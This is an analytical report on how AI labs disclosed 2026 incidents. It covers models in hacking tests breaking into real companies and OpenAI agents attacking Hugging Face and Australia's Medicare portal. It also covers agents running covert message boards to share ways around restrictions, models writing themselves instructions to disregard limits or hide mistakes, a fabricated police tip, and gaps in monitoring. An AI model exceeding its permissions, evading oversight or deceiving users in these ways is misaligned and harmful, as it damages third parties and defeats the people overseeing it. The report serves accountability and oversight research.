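Outsiders can rarely compare how quickly labs report incidents, because the incidents differ too much. In 2026, a fault at a shared supplier made the comparison easier. Irregular, a security-testing company, ran exercises for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in which models were supposed to attack simulated companies. But the test machines could reach the real internet, and models from all four companies broke into real systems. Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account six days after learning of the break-ins. Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks, until the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

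### The fault in the tests

In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, describes one that simulated a malicious employee's attack on a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name and checked whether real companies used it, but they missed a little-known website with a matching address. The models attacked the simulated company in most runs, but in a few, usually after hundreds of steps, they attacked the real one.

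Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models that they had no internet access, so the models had some reason to mistake a real server for part of the game. Both labs had also switched off some of the safeguards that protect their released models, to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

The companies disagree about who was to blame for the open connection. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with Irregular, while Meta blamed Irregular alone. In *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*, Sabin (2026) cites a source who said the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the tests had run without properly configured isolation controls, and he mentioned time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

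Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Lahav's remark is the most direct evidence in this case that speed reduced care, but he has an interest in making his company look rushed rather than careless. Time pressure on each test doesn't explain why nobody noticed the open connection for months.

The shared fault makes the comparison fairer, but the four companies' models didn't all do the same thing. Irregular traces every case to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic's three intrusions came from three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, similarly objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause doesn't turn several incidents into one.

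### What each company knew and when

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | From April, for the three cases published in July | Not stated | Early July | May |
| Awareness | 24 July, through its own review | 29 July, from Irregular | Late July, from Irregular | Late July, from Irregular |
| Notification of victims | 27 July, but one of three hard to reach | By 4 August | No date given | No date given |
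| Publication | 30 July | 4 August | 5 August | 18 September |
| Disclosure trigger | Own decision, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack | Apparently its own decision | Report in The Information | Questions from the *Wall Street Journal* |
| Days from event to publication | 91–120 for the earliest of the three | Unknown | About 30 | 110–140 |
| **Days from awareness to publication** | **6** | **6** | **5–9** | **49–53** |

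The most complete dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. It checked 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. On the first day it found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its hacking tests, and by the next day it had identified three intrusions across six runs. Its delay was six days, or seven counting from the first suspicious transcript. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also describes the review as a response to OpenAI's disclosure.

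OpenAI (2026) disclosed its case in a blog post on 4 August. The same post covered an unrelated test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which an OpenAI model had also acted outside its limits. The institute had told OpenAI about this only the day before and published its own account, which may have influenced OpenAI's choice of date. Anthropic had also named Irregular by then, so reporters were likely to question Irregular's other customers. OpenAI chose to publish, but it had reason to expect the story to come out anyway.

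OpenAI didn't say when the intrusion happened. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the incidents to May, but at least one of Anthropic's was in April and Meta's was in July.

Meta disclosed the intrusion in a short statement from its spokesman, Andy Stone. Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* reports that he said Meta had learned of the intrusion from Irregular and would publish a full retrospective once it had the facts. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* notes that The Information had reported the intrusion earlier that day. Meta may already have been preparing an announcement, so the date of its statement doesn't show how long it would have waited if a journalist hadn't found the story.

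Meta and Google have not given the exact day on which Irregular told them about the open connection. Anthropic told Irregular about it on 27 July, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about it before Anthropic's review. Irregular says it told the other labs in late July, so it must have done so between 27 and 31 July, which gives the ranges in the table.

Google confirmed its three intrusions on Friday 18 September. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected organisations. A spokesperson added that Google had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Neither said when, so Google may have informed everyone affected long before it told the public, or only recently.

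The table also shows how long incidents went unnoticed, which the disclosure delay leaves out. Anthropic published within a week of finding its cases, but the earliest of them had gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days. Google took 57 to 91 days to learn of its own, and only because Irregular told it. Anthropic is the only one of the four companies known to have discovered its incidents itself, and it says it looked because a rival had reported a different attack.

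### What Irregular kept to itself

Irregular knew that Google was affected before the public did. On 7 August, an Irregular spokesperson refused to say whether the fault had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. A week later, Irregular wrote that it had timed its account "to follow public comments from all relevant customers". Google had not commented publicly, although Irregular later said it had told every relevant lab in late July.

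Irregular may have meant only the customers that wanted to comment. Most readers would still have concluded that no other lab was involved. Irregular makes its money from these labs and needs them to trust it with unreleased models, so it has a strong reason to let them decide what to publish. Its contracts may also have required it to keep quiet, but nobody has published them.

Irregular's account doesn't give the total number of incidents or their dates. It says only that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The UK institute gave the number of incidents in its own tests and when it detected them. The Record reported that Irregular didn't say whether anyone had told the victims. The version on Irregular's website does say so, twice, so either the newspaper missed this or Irregular added it later.

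Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor. That should prevent this fault, but it also makes the tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet.

### Google's case for saying nothing

Google argued that the intrusions didn't warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm, and compared them to a bug bounty, according to A News, a Turkish outlet that summarised the *Wall Street Journal*'s report. In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and pays them for what they find. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also said its safety checks had worked as intended and its model, Gemini, hadn't acted against its training. Gemini had guessed a password in one case and used login details that it found in public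 in the other two. Google said that Gemini stopped each time once it recognised that the systems were real.

Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, disagreed. He told the *Journal* that the underlying problem was models "going outside the bounds of what they should be doing" and carrying out real cyberattacks. The bug bounty comparison doesn't address his objection, because a company that offers a bounty agrees to the search and sets its rules, and these three companies had done neither.

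The absence of harm is a better argument, but outsiders can't check it because Google hasn't named the victims and none of them seems to have spoken publicly. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini reportedly took no information. Even if that is true, each victim would have had to investigate the intrusion and replace the login details involved.

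Anthropic's later tests are a reason not to rely too much on the fact that Gemini stopped. An internal Anthropic research model also broke into a company and stopped when it realised the company was real. In September, Anthropic reported that it had rerun the model from different points in the incident. In most runs the model kept attacking, so Anthropic concluded that the original stop may have been luck. Three stops by Gemini are better evidence than one, but Google doesn't appear to have published similar reruns, or transcripts that would let others judge.

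Constantin's interpretation is more favorable to Google. She argues that one badly configured test is mainly a problem with a supplier, whereas we would learn a lot about the models if four labs had separately lost control of them. If she is right, Google would have lost little by disclosing, because three rivals had already described the same fault and Google could have blamed Irregular, as Meta did.

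Google's silence also made it harder for the public to learn how widespread the fault was and how different models react when they reach a real system, because they had no information from one of the four developers.

### Why the delays differed

The order in which the companies published matches the severity of their incidents fairly closely. One of Anthropic's models took login details from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another Anthropic model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen login details to get further into a security company's systems. Meta's model accessed information and changed a website's database. OpenAI's model exploited a real website and used login details it found there, while Google's model apparently took nothing.

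Dye's disclosure model predicts the opposite, that companies hide their worst news. The labs may instead have followed a norm of publishing when someone has been harmed. But Meta, whose model changed a victim's data, hadn't published anything before The Information did.

Google may have stayed silent because its model stopped itself, which it gave as a reason. But Anthropic published the case in which its research model also stopped. Anthropic already had two more serious cases to report, and might not have published this one if it had been the only one. OpenAI couldn't have given the same reason, because its model apparently never realised that its target was real.

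Size and finances separate the companies more clearly. Anthropic and OpenAI, which disclosed without a news report forcing them to, were private companies that mainly sell AI. Google and Meta are much larger, publicly traded companies that earn most of their money from advertising. A few small break-ins would barely affect Google's share price, but an AI company's customers and future investors might want to know how it handles a model that attacks third parties.

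Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to list their shares. They published quickly, although a planned listing in theory gives a company a reason to hide bad news. Fear of lawsuits from investors could explain this, because a company that leaves important facts out of its prospectus can be liable. They may also have wanted to reassure investors, who had just learned about the Hugging Face attack. The comparison can't separate these motives from the effects of size or dependence on AI, because listing plans, size and dependence on AI all divide the four companies in the same way.

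Legal advice is even harder to assess because it is confidential. The intrusions could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta didn't answer Martin's questions about possible lawsuits or contact from the police. On legal risk alone, Anthropic had the most reason to stay quiet, because its models had done the most damage. Its lawyers may have considered prompt disclosure safer, and outsiders can't tell whether Google's lawyers took a different view.

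Disclosure also drew political scrutiny. In a letter two days after Meta's statement, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's safeguards, containment and monitoring were adequate. Google's managers could see this reaction. It might explain why Google stayed quiet after 7 August, but not why it stayed quiet the week before, when it already knew of its own incident.

A rival's earlier disclosure best explains the timing of the first announcements. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic's search led Irregular to warn the other labs. Meta described its intrusion as similar to "previously reported instances with other companies", which made it sound less unusual. Theory predicts this pattern when labs prefer to disclose second.

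Google had the same opportunity and didn't take it. Irregular's work for Google DeepMind was public knowledge, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, so outsiders had some reason to suspect that Google was affected too. In the disclosure models, silence hurts a company more when outsiders have such suspicions. Google's silence seems to have done it little harm until a newspaper discovered the facts.

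### What Anthropic's speed cost

Anthropic's first account needed substantial corrections. The company had used an automated search to get through the transcripts quickly, and in August it discovered that the search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Those runs contained a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these.

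The July account also understated what had happened. Anthropic had written that its model Opus 4.7 took login details and gained access to a database. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it considered the models' behaviour misaligned. Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package, had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this evidence clearer, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what its models believed, and said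 its wish to disclose quickly had limited its early analysis.

The early interpretation also suited Anthropic commercially. In its July account, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing but listed several ways its own incidents differed, most of them favourable to Anthropic. Speed may explain the mistake, but a company under time pressure can still choose which uncertain claims to make. Anthropic could have published the facts on 30 July and left the models' motives open.

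These corrections don't show that Anthropic should have waited until September. The public learned about three real intrusions from the July account, which also gave other labs a reason to check their own tests. The account would have been even better if Anthropic had marked more clearly which parts it had confirmed.

### How much four cases can support

Two of the four companies disclosed without waiting for a news report. There are six ways to choose two companies out of four, so any characteristic that exactly two of them share has a one in six chance of matching this result by luck. Someone who checked six unrelated characteristics of this kind would have a 67% chance of finding at least one match. The match with company size or share listing is therefore weak evidence that either one affected disclosure.

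The companies also reacted to each other, so they aren't even four independent cases. If OpenAI had not reported the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic might not have searched its records, and the other three might never have learned about their own intrusions.

The comparison much more strongly supports a narrower conclusion, that the time needed for an investigation can't explain Google's seven weeks of silence. Anthropic and OpenAI published useful accounts of such intrusions within a week of learning about them. Google had a simpler task, since its rivals had already explained the fault and, by Google's account, its own models had done no damage. Google didn't claim that the investigation caused the delay.

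The cases provide little evidence about the effect of leadership, because none of the companies has revealed who decided when to publish. OpenAI's speed here also doesn't seem to be simply a result of who was in charge. Under the same chief executive, it kept another incident from that year private until Reuters reported it.

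## How other incidents of 2026 became public

Most of the other AI incidents that became public in 2026 involved OpenAI's agents, and outsiders usually helped expose them. The first public account sometimes came from a victim or independent researchers, and once from a prime minister. Unlike the intrusions in Irregular's tests, these cases don't share a single cause, so a longer delay may reflect a harder investigation as well as a company less willing to disclose.

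### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, and they had first run code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The dates on OpenAI's side come from the company's summary of its own investigation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 19 July, OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual use of login details for an internal server. They traced this to the agents and, on 20 July, connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. The disclosure delay was one day, or two counting from the alert.

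Hugging Face's announcement probably shortened the delay. It gave OpenAI's staff a public report of a break-in to compare with their logs. It also meant that OpenAI was unlikely to keep the incident secret for long, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and might have traced it. The case shows that OpenAI can publish within a day, but not that it would have done so if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack.

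OpenAI (2026) first published a brief notice, which it updated during the investigation. On 28 July it added that none of its upcoming models had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. A day later it announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the agents' behaviour. OpenAI and the two research groups published their full reports on 26 August, though Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. Because OpenAI published the short notice first, the public learned of the attack five weeks before the investigators finished.

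The delay is much longer if counted from late May, when one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. That was already an incident, but the public seems to have learned of it only from the August report, about three months later. OpenAI was therefore slow to disclose these earlier escapes, although it disclosed the attack that followed very quickly.

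### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also been leaving each other messages on DseWiki, a German site for software developers. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) dates their first successful post to 24 May and the end of the activity to 22 June. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the agents added roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were working on ordinary web searches rather than hacking tests, and used the wiki to share answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

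Two outsiders discovered the posts in late August. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) identifies them as Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned researcher. They had no tip and no access to OpenAI's systems. According to Mowshowitz, they found the posts partly by asking an OpenAI model where it would look for message boards if it went rogue. They and two colleagues published their findings on 4 September, the same day as Reuters, and OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September.

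Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't give a date, but Mowshowitz thinks it knew by 21 or 22 June, because visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses appeared on the wiki just before the agents stopped posting. That is good evidence that someone or something at OpenAI reacted, but the addresses don't show who was visiting or what they understood.

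OpenAI said that it had treated the wiki as a misalignment finding, and that the industry had no standard for reporting those. Some of its earlier behaviour fits this. On 20 July, it chose to publish *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes failures it had seen while staff tried out a model built for long tasks, and how it had suspended access to the model. But OpenAI could have published a similar post about the wiki in July or August. The incident was also more than a laboratory observation, because the owner of an outside website had been deleting the agents' messages.

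Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI later denied that any of its lawyers had pressured the employees. As Nolan describes them, both statements could be true, because the employees accused executives and the denial concerns lawyers.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. The company's reply on 31 August didn't mention the wiki. Mowshowitz calls this a cover-up because he thinks one of the questions clearly asked about such incidents. If he is right, the research label doesn't explain the omission, since the lawmakers weren't asking how OpenAI classified its cases. By the time OpenAI replied, its security team had also recorded a break-in at an Australian government website.

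The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. If the report arrived before 4 September, OpenAI told a regulator before the public knew; otherwise, the news coverage may have prompted the report.

Von Arx doubts that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. Her view is plausible only if OpenAI knew about the incident by late June, as she and Mowshowitz believe. Even then, OpenAI might have prevented the attack without publishing anything. The managers who responded to a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the agents' message board, and a clear internal warning might have made them stop the tests.

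### Government websites

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. These dates come from government documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

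OpenAI told the victim 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after learning of it. The gap is 84 days if counted from the American date of the break-in (18 June) to the Australian date of the email (10 September), but that mixes two time zones.

The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about it on 19 September. Albanese told the public on 23 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

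OpenAI may not have caused the last 13 days of silence. On 18 September, one of the responsible minister's staff asked whether OpenAI's new reporting targets meant that it would soon disclose the breach. The agency's head of information security later replied that he would ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Services Australia was still checking its logs, which is a legitimate reason to wait, but the messages also show that officials worried OpenAI might go public before the government was ready, possibly because they wanted to protect the government's reputation.

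The four weeks before the email are harder to defend. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that OpenAI later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and promised that it would notify affected parties immediately in future. Sam Altman had declined to appear.

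OpenAI's agents had reached other Australian systems, including a crime-mapping tool and a wildfire database in New South Wales and a health reporting system in Victoria. The company disclosed one break-in at a New South Wales government website on a Friday evening, four days before Kwon's hearing. News released on a Friday evening tends to get little attention, but the coming hearing also gave OpenAI a reason to publish before the weekend ended.

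By 25 September, two days after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. As far as press reports show, it hasn't given the dates needed to calculate a delay for those cases. The Australian announcement may have hastened this disclosure, since it gave reporters and officials in other countries a reason to ask whether similar incidents had happened there.

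Many more organisations learned of problems privately. OpenAI is reviewing its records month by month, back to November 2025. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that by early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was spending over $500,000 a day on the review. The company says it sends a notice whenever an agent's activity exposes a possible security weakness, even if it isn't clear that the information was private, so not every notice necessarily means a break-in. Only a small share of the recipients are publicly known.

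### Wikimedia's own search

After the other disclosures, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records for signs of OpenAI's agents and announced on 5 October that it had found them. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits* (2026) reports that the agents had made unauthorised edits, nearly all on test pages that ordinary readers don't see, and sent millions of automated requests. The foundation said the requests may have contributed to a partial outage in May of a service for searching Wikidata, its database of facts. It found no sign that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

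OpenAI thanked the Wikimedia Foundation for its findings but said it hadn't yet verified that its agents caused the outage, according to Mint's *OpenAI bots made millions of Wikipedia requests, may have contributed to outage*. It isn't known whether OpenAI's own review had found the activity before Wikimedia shared its evidence. If it hadn't, Wikimedia was better than OpenAI at detecting OpenAI's agents, at least until October. Wikimedia complained about how much work it took to identify the agents and asked AI companies to make their agents easy for site owners to recognise.

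### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic also reviewed its own records and in August found the fourth intrusion, which had taken place in January. It disclosed the intrusion in September. In October it published a smaller case, in which a Claude model had sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder.

An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip on 18 July during an automated test in which it invented and performed tasks on randomly chosen websites. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Both Anthropic and the police published accounts on 9 October. Anthropic had told the police that it planned a report, so it appears to have made its own decision to publish, though it could no longer count on keeping the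 matter secret once the police knew.

The police called the two-month delay "in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to report it. Most of the criticism therefore applies to its monitoring, although nine days is still a long time to leave a false statement in a murder case uncorrected.

Anthropic said the incidents in its report had "minimal real-world impact", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. That seems right for the false murder tip, which went to spam and never reached investigators. But the police department's spam filter prevented any harm, and Anthropic had no control over it. Anthropic's instructions had forbidden the model to log in, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

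The same report described a model that submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*, adds that Anthropic notified every agency involved and briefed the White House on the cases involving American government bodies. Anthropic didn't name the second website, so outsiders can't compare its account with the victim's, as they can in the Philadelphia case.

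### Moonshot AI and the labs that said nothing

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has also disclosed a misalignment incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists it with Anthropic and Meta as a company that reported such incidents "months after the fact". A company may not have known about an incident for all of that time. Anthropic's first three intrusions became public months after they happened, but only six days after Anthropic learned of them. Moonshot AI may have disclosed its incident just as quickly after discovering it, or it may have known for months.

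Among the best-known American frontier labs, only xAI seems to have disclosed no incident of this kind. Google confirmed its intrusions only when a newspaper asked, and neither Google nor Meta appears to have published the results of a wider search like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. This doesn't mean that these three companies' agents behave better, since OpenAI's count rose sharply once it started paying for a review of old records.

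### Counting from the event and from awareness

In the table below, publication means the first public account that linked the incident to the lab. The three cases OpenAI itself published on 16 September come from its first batch of misalignment reports. Where only the month is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible delay.

| Lab and incident | Days from event to publication | Days from awareness to publication | Who made it public |
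|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | OpenAI, after the victim had reported the attack |
| OpenAI, instructions hidden in summaries | 60 | 38 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 83 | 11 | Anthropic and the police |
| OpenAI, Medicare | 97 | At least 42 | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI, German wiki | 103 | Several weeks; 74–75 if staff knew in June | Outside researchers and Reuters |
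| OpenAI, use of an exposed access key | 124 | 114 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Wikimedia | 127–157, counting from the May outage | Unknown | The victim |
| Anthropic, fourth intrusion | 213–272 | 1–60 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, file uploaded to serve as a citation | 320–350 | 114 | OpenAI |

The companies can rank in opposite orders depending on whether the delay is counted from the incident or from when the company learned of it. OpenAI published the case of the hidden instructions 60 days after it happened, and Anthropic published the case of the false tip after 83 days. Counted from when each company learned of its case, OpenAI took 38 days and Anthropic took 11. The reversal is larger for OpenAI's use of an exposed key and Anthropic's fourth intrusion. OpenAI's case became public 124 days after it happened and Anthropic's at least 213 days after, but OpenAI had known about its case for 114 days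 and Anthropic for at most 60.

The results for notification are similar. The Philadelphia police waited 81 days after the event to be notified and Services Australia waited 83, so from the victims' point of view the two companies were about equally slow. But once they had discovered the incidents, Anthropic took nine days to notify the victims and OpenAI took at least 29. Anthropic's main weakness in these cases was detection, while OpenAI was also slow to report what it had detected.

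That conclusion is tentative. The Medicare break-in was technically more complicated than a false tip, and OpenAI was examining far more cases at the time. OpenAI's one-day delay after linking its agents to Hugging Face is also the shortest in the table. Comparing averages would be misleading, because each lab chose most of the cases it published.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI announced its framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September, eleven days after it acknowledged the wiki incident. Any employee can flag a case and ask for it to be made public. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know and whether anyone outside the company was affected. They also assign the case to one of three tracks.

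| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, especially if it involves third parties | None |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, each report that OpenAI publishes should describe the behaviour, any harm, how OpenAI discovered it and what the company will do about it. OpenAI is prepared to publish before it has fully explained or fixed the behaviour, which removes an easy excuse for delay.

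The first six reports illustrate the range of cases OpenAI has in mind:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into the summaries it used to continue its work, including one to disregard its normal limits.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, used such summaries to tell itself to hide mistakes from users.
- A model looking for earnings figures used someone's exposed access key without permission, failed to get the figures and made them up.
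- A model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source.
- Models in separate training runs used an internal software server to exchange messages.
- Agents working on the same spreadsheet shared it through a public file-hosting site.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for most of them. OpenAI found the first on 9 August, the second on 9 July, and the third and fourth on 25 May. It took 38 to 114 days to publish these four. The quickest took 27 business days, more than twice the longer of the new targets. The targets didn't exist when OpenAI found these cases, so it hadn't missed them, but it would have to publish much faster to meet them.

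Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026), a Romanian account, reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected instructions to hide mistakes or other misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it checked while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. The lower rate is encouraging if the monitoring was equally good for both models. If Astra hides such instructions better, the true difference is smaller.

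The access key case does not fit well in a framework about misalignment. The model used a key belonging to somebody outside OpenAI to get into a service, which makes the case an incident as well as a misalignment finding. Even so, the public did not learn of it for 114 days.

Few later cases show whether OpenAI met its targets. It appears to have met the shorter one for the agent that reached the internet on 20 September, because it had published an account by 25 September, at most five business days later. There seems to be no reliable discovery date for the agents that turned off safety alerts, which OpenAI reported in October. The other prominent cases of that autumn involved third parties, so they probably belonged on the track without a target. Anthropic disclosed the false police tip nine business days after finding it, which would have missed OpenAI's shorter target but met the longer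 one.

The targets are strict if the count begins when staff discover the behaviour, but if it begins when they assign a track, a case could wait for weeks before the count starts. For outsiders to check, OpenAI would have to publish the dates of discovery, assignment and publication for every case.

The framework also sets no deadline for the kind of case that led to it. OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have gone to the large investigation track, Varghese reported, and the wiki and Medicare cases probably would have too. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it, so a complex investigation doesn't prevent an early notice. Setting a deadline for announcing an incident, but not for explaining it, would be a modest change that closes most of the gap. Kwon's promise of immediate notice covers victims but not the public.

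### What investigators found about monitoring and haste

The most detailed findings about the attack on Hugging Face come from OpenAI, which investigated itself with help from outside security advisers. Its report describes a failure of monitoring and a failure to act on what monitoring had detected.

OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. It used the software on many training runs, but not on the hacking tests that led to the attack. OpenAI later tried it on records of the incident and estimated that it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat too favourable, because OpenAI tested its August version, after using lessons from the attack to make it better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

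People had also seen warnings. After the internal team's observation in late May, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that staff traced this alert to agents using the message board, but that the tests continued. On 4 July, the agents' activity took down the internal server they were using. Security staff opened an incident the next day, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board. Staff didn't yet understand that the agents had been communicating and escaping to the internet. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

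OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs. It has since set clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a test or allow it to restart. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS (not the Indian news agency), also identifies gaps in monitoring and governance. It adds that the 37-page report does not settle which standards the industry should adopt.

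None of this shows that haste was a cause. OpenAI blames training that had rewarded cheating, tests with no safe way to give up, missing monitors and poor escalation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A team might leave such tasks in a test because it was in a hurry, or because it wanted to know whether the next model could solve them.

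Some facts are consistent with pressure for speed. The tests restarted within days of a serious security problem that nobody had fully explained, and the monitoring OpenAI later required uses a lot of computing power. The company says its new safeguards have come at "significant cost and delays to frontier research", so doing without them had saved time. But staff may have left the monitors off because they believed the tests were sealed off from the internet, and they may have restarted the tests because the people in charge had never heard about the message board. OpenAI also had little reason to blame its schedule in its own report.

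METR and Redwood Research gave a more independent view, but they studied the agents' behaviour rather than the company's deadlines. According to Mowshowitz, the period they examined began on 26 June, so it left out the wiki and the warnings of late May.

In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to demand further details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, as CyberScoop reported. A non-profit group has sued the company over the attack, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Australia set up a government taskforce in addition to its parliamentary inquiry. None of these actions seems to have led to a published finding on whether commercial pressure contributed.

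The subpoena and the lawsuit could produce better evidence than any report so far, because they can give access to internal messages. Messages showing that a manager rejected a request to monitor the hacking tests in order to protect a launch date would be strong evidence that haste reduced care. If the messages showed that nobody had thought of monitoring those tests, the main cause would more likely be an oversight, though people also overlook more when they are short of time.

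## What staff say and what leaders do

The most direct evidence that rushing made OpenAI less careful comes from its own staff. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives gave this account in a letter to Sam Altman on 29 October, citing the *New York Times*.

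If the account is accurate, executives knew about a gap in monitoring and put the schedule first. The two employees had reported the danger internally, so fear of speaking up didn't cause this failure. But the public has only a summary of the exchange, which doesn't show whether the employees meant the hacking tests in particular, or whether the executives refused more monitoring or only postponed it. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its August reply to them. That reply didn't mention the German wiki either.

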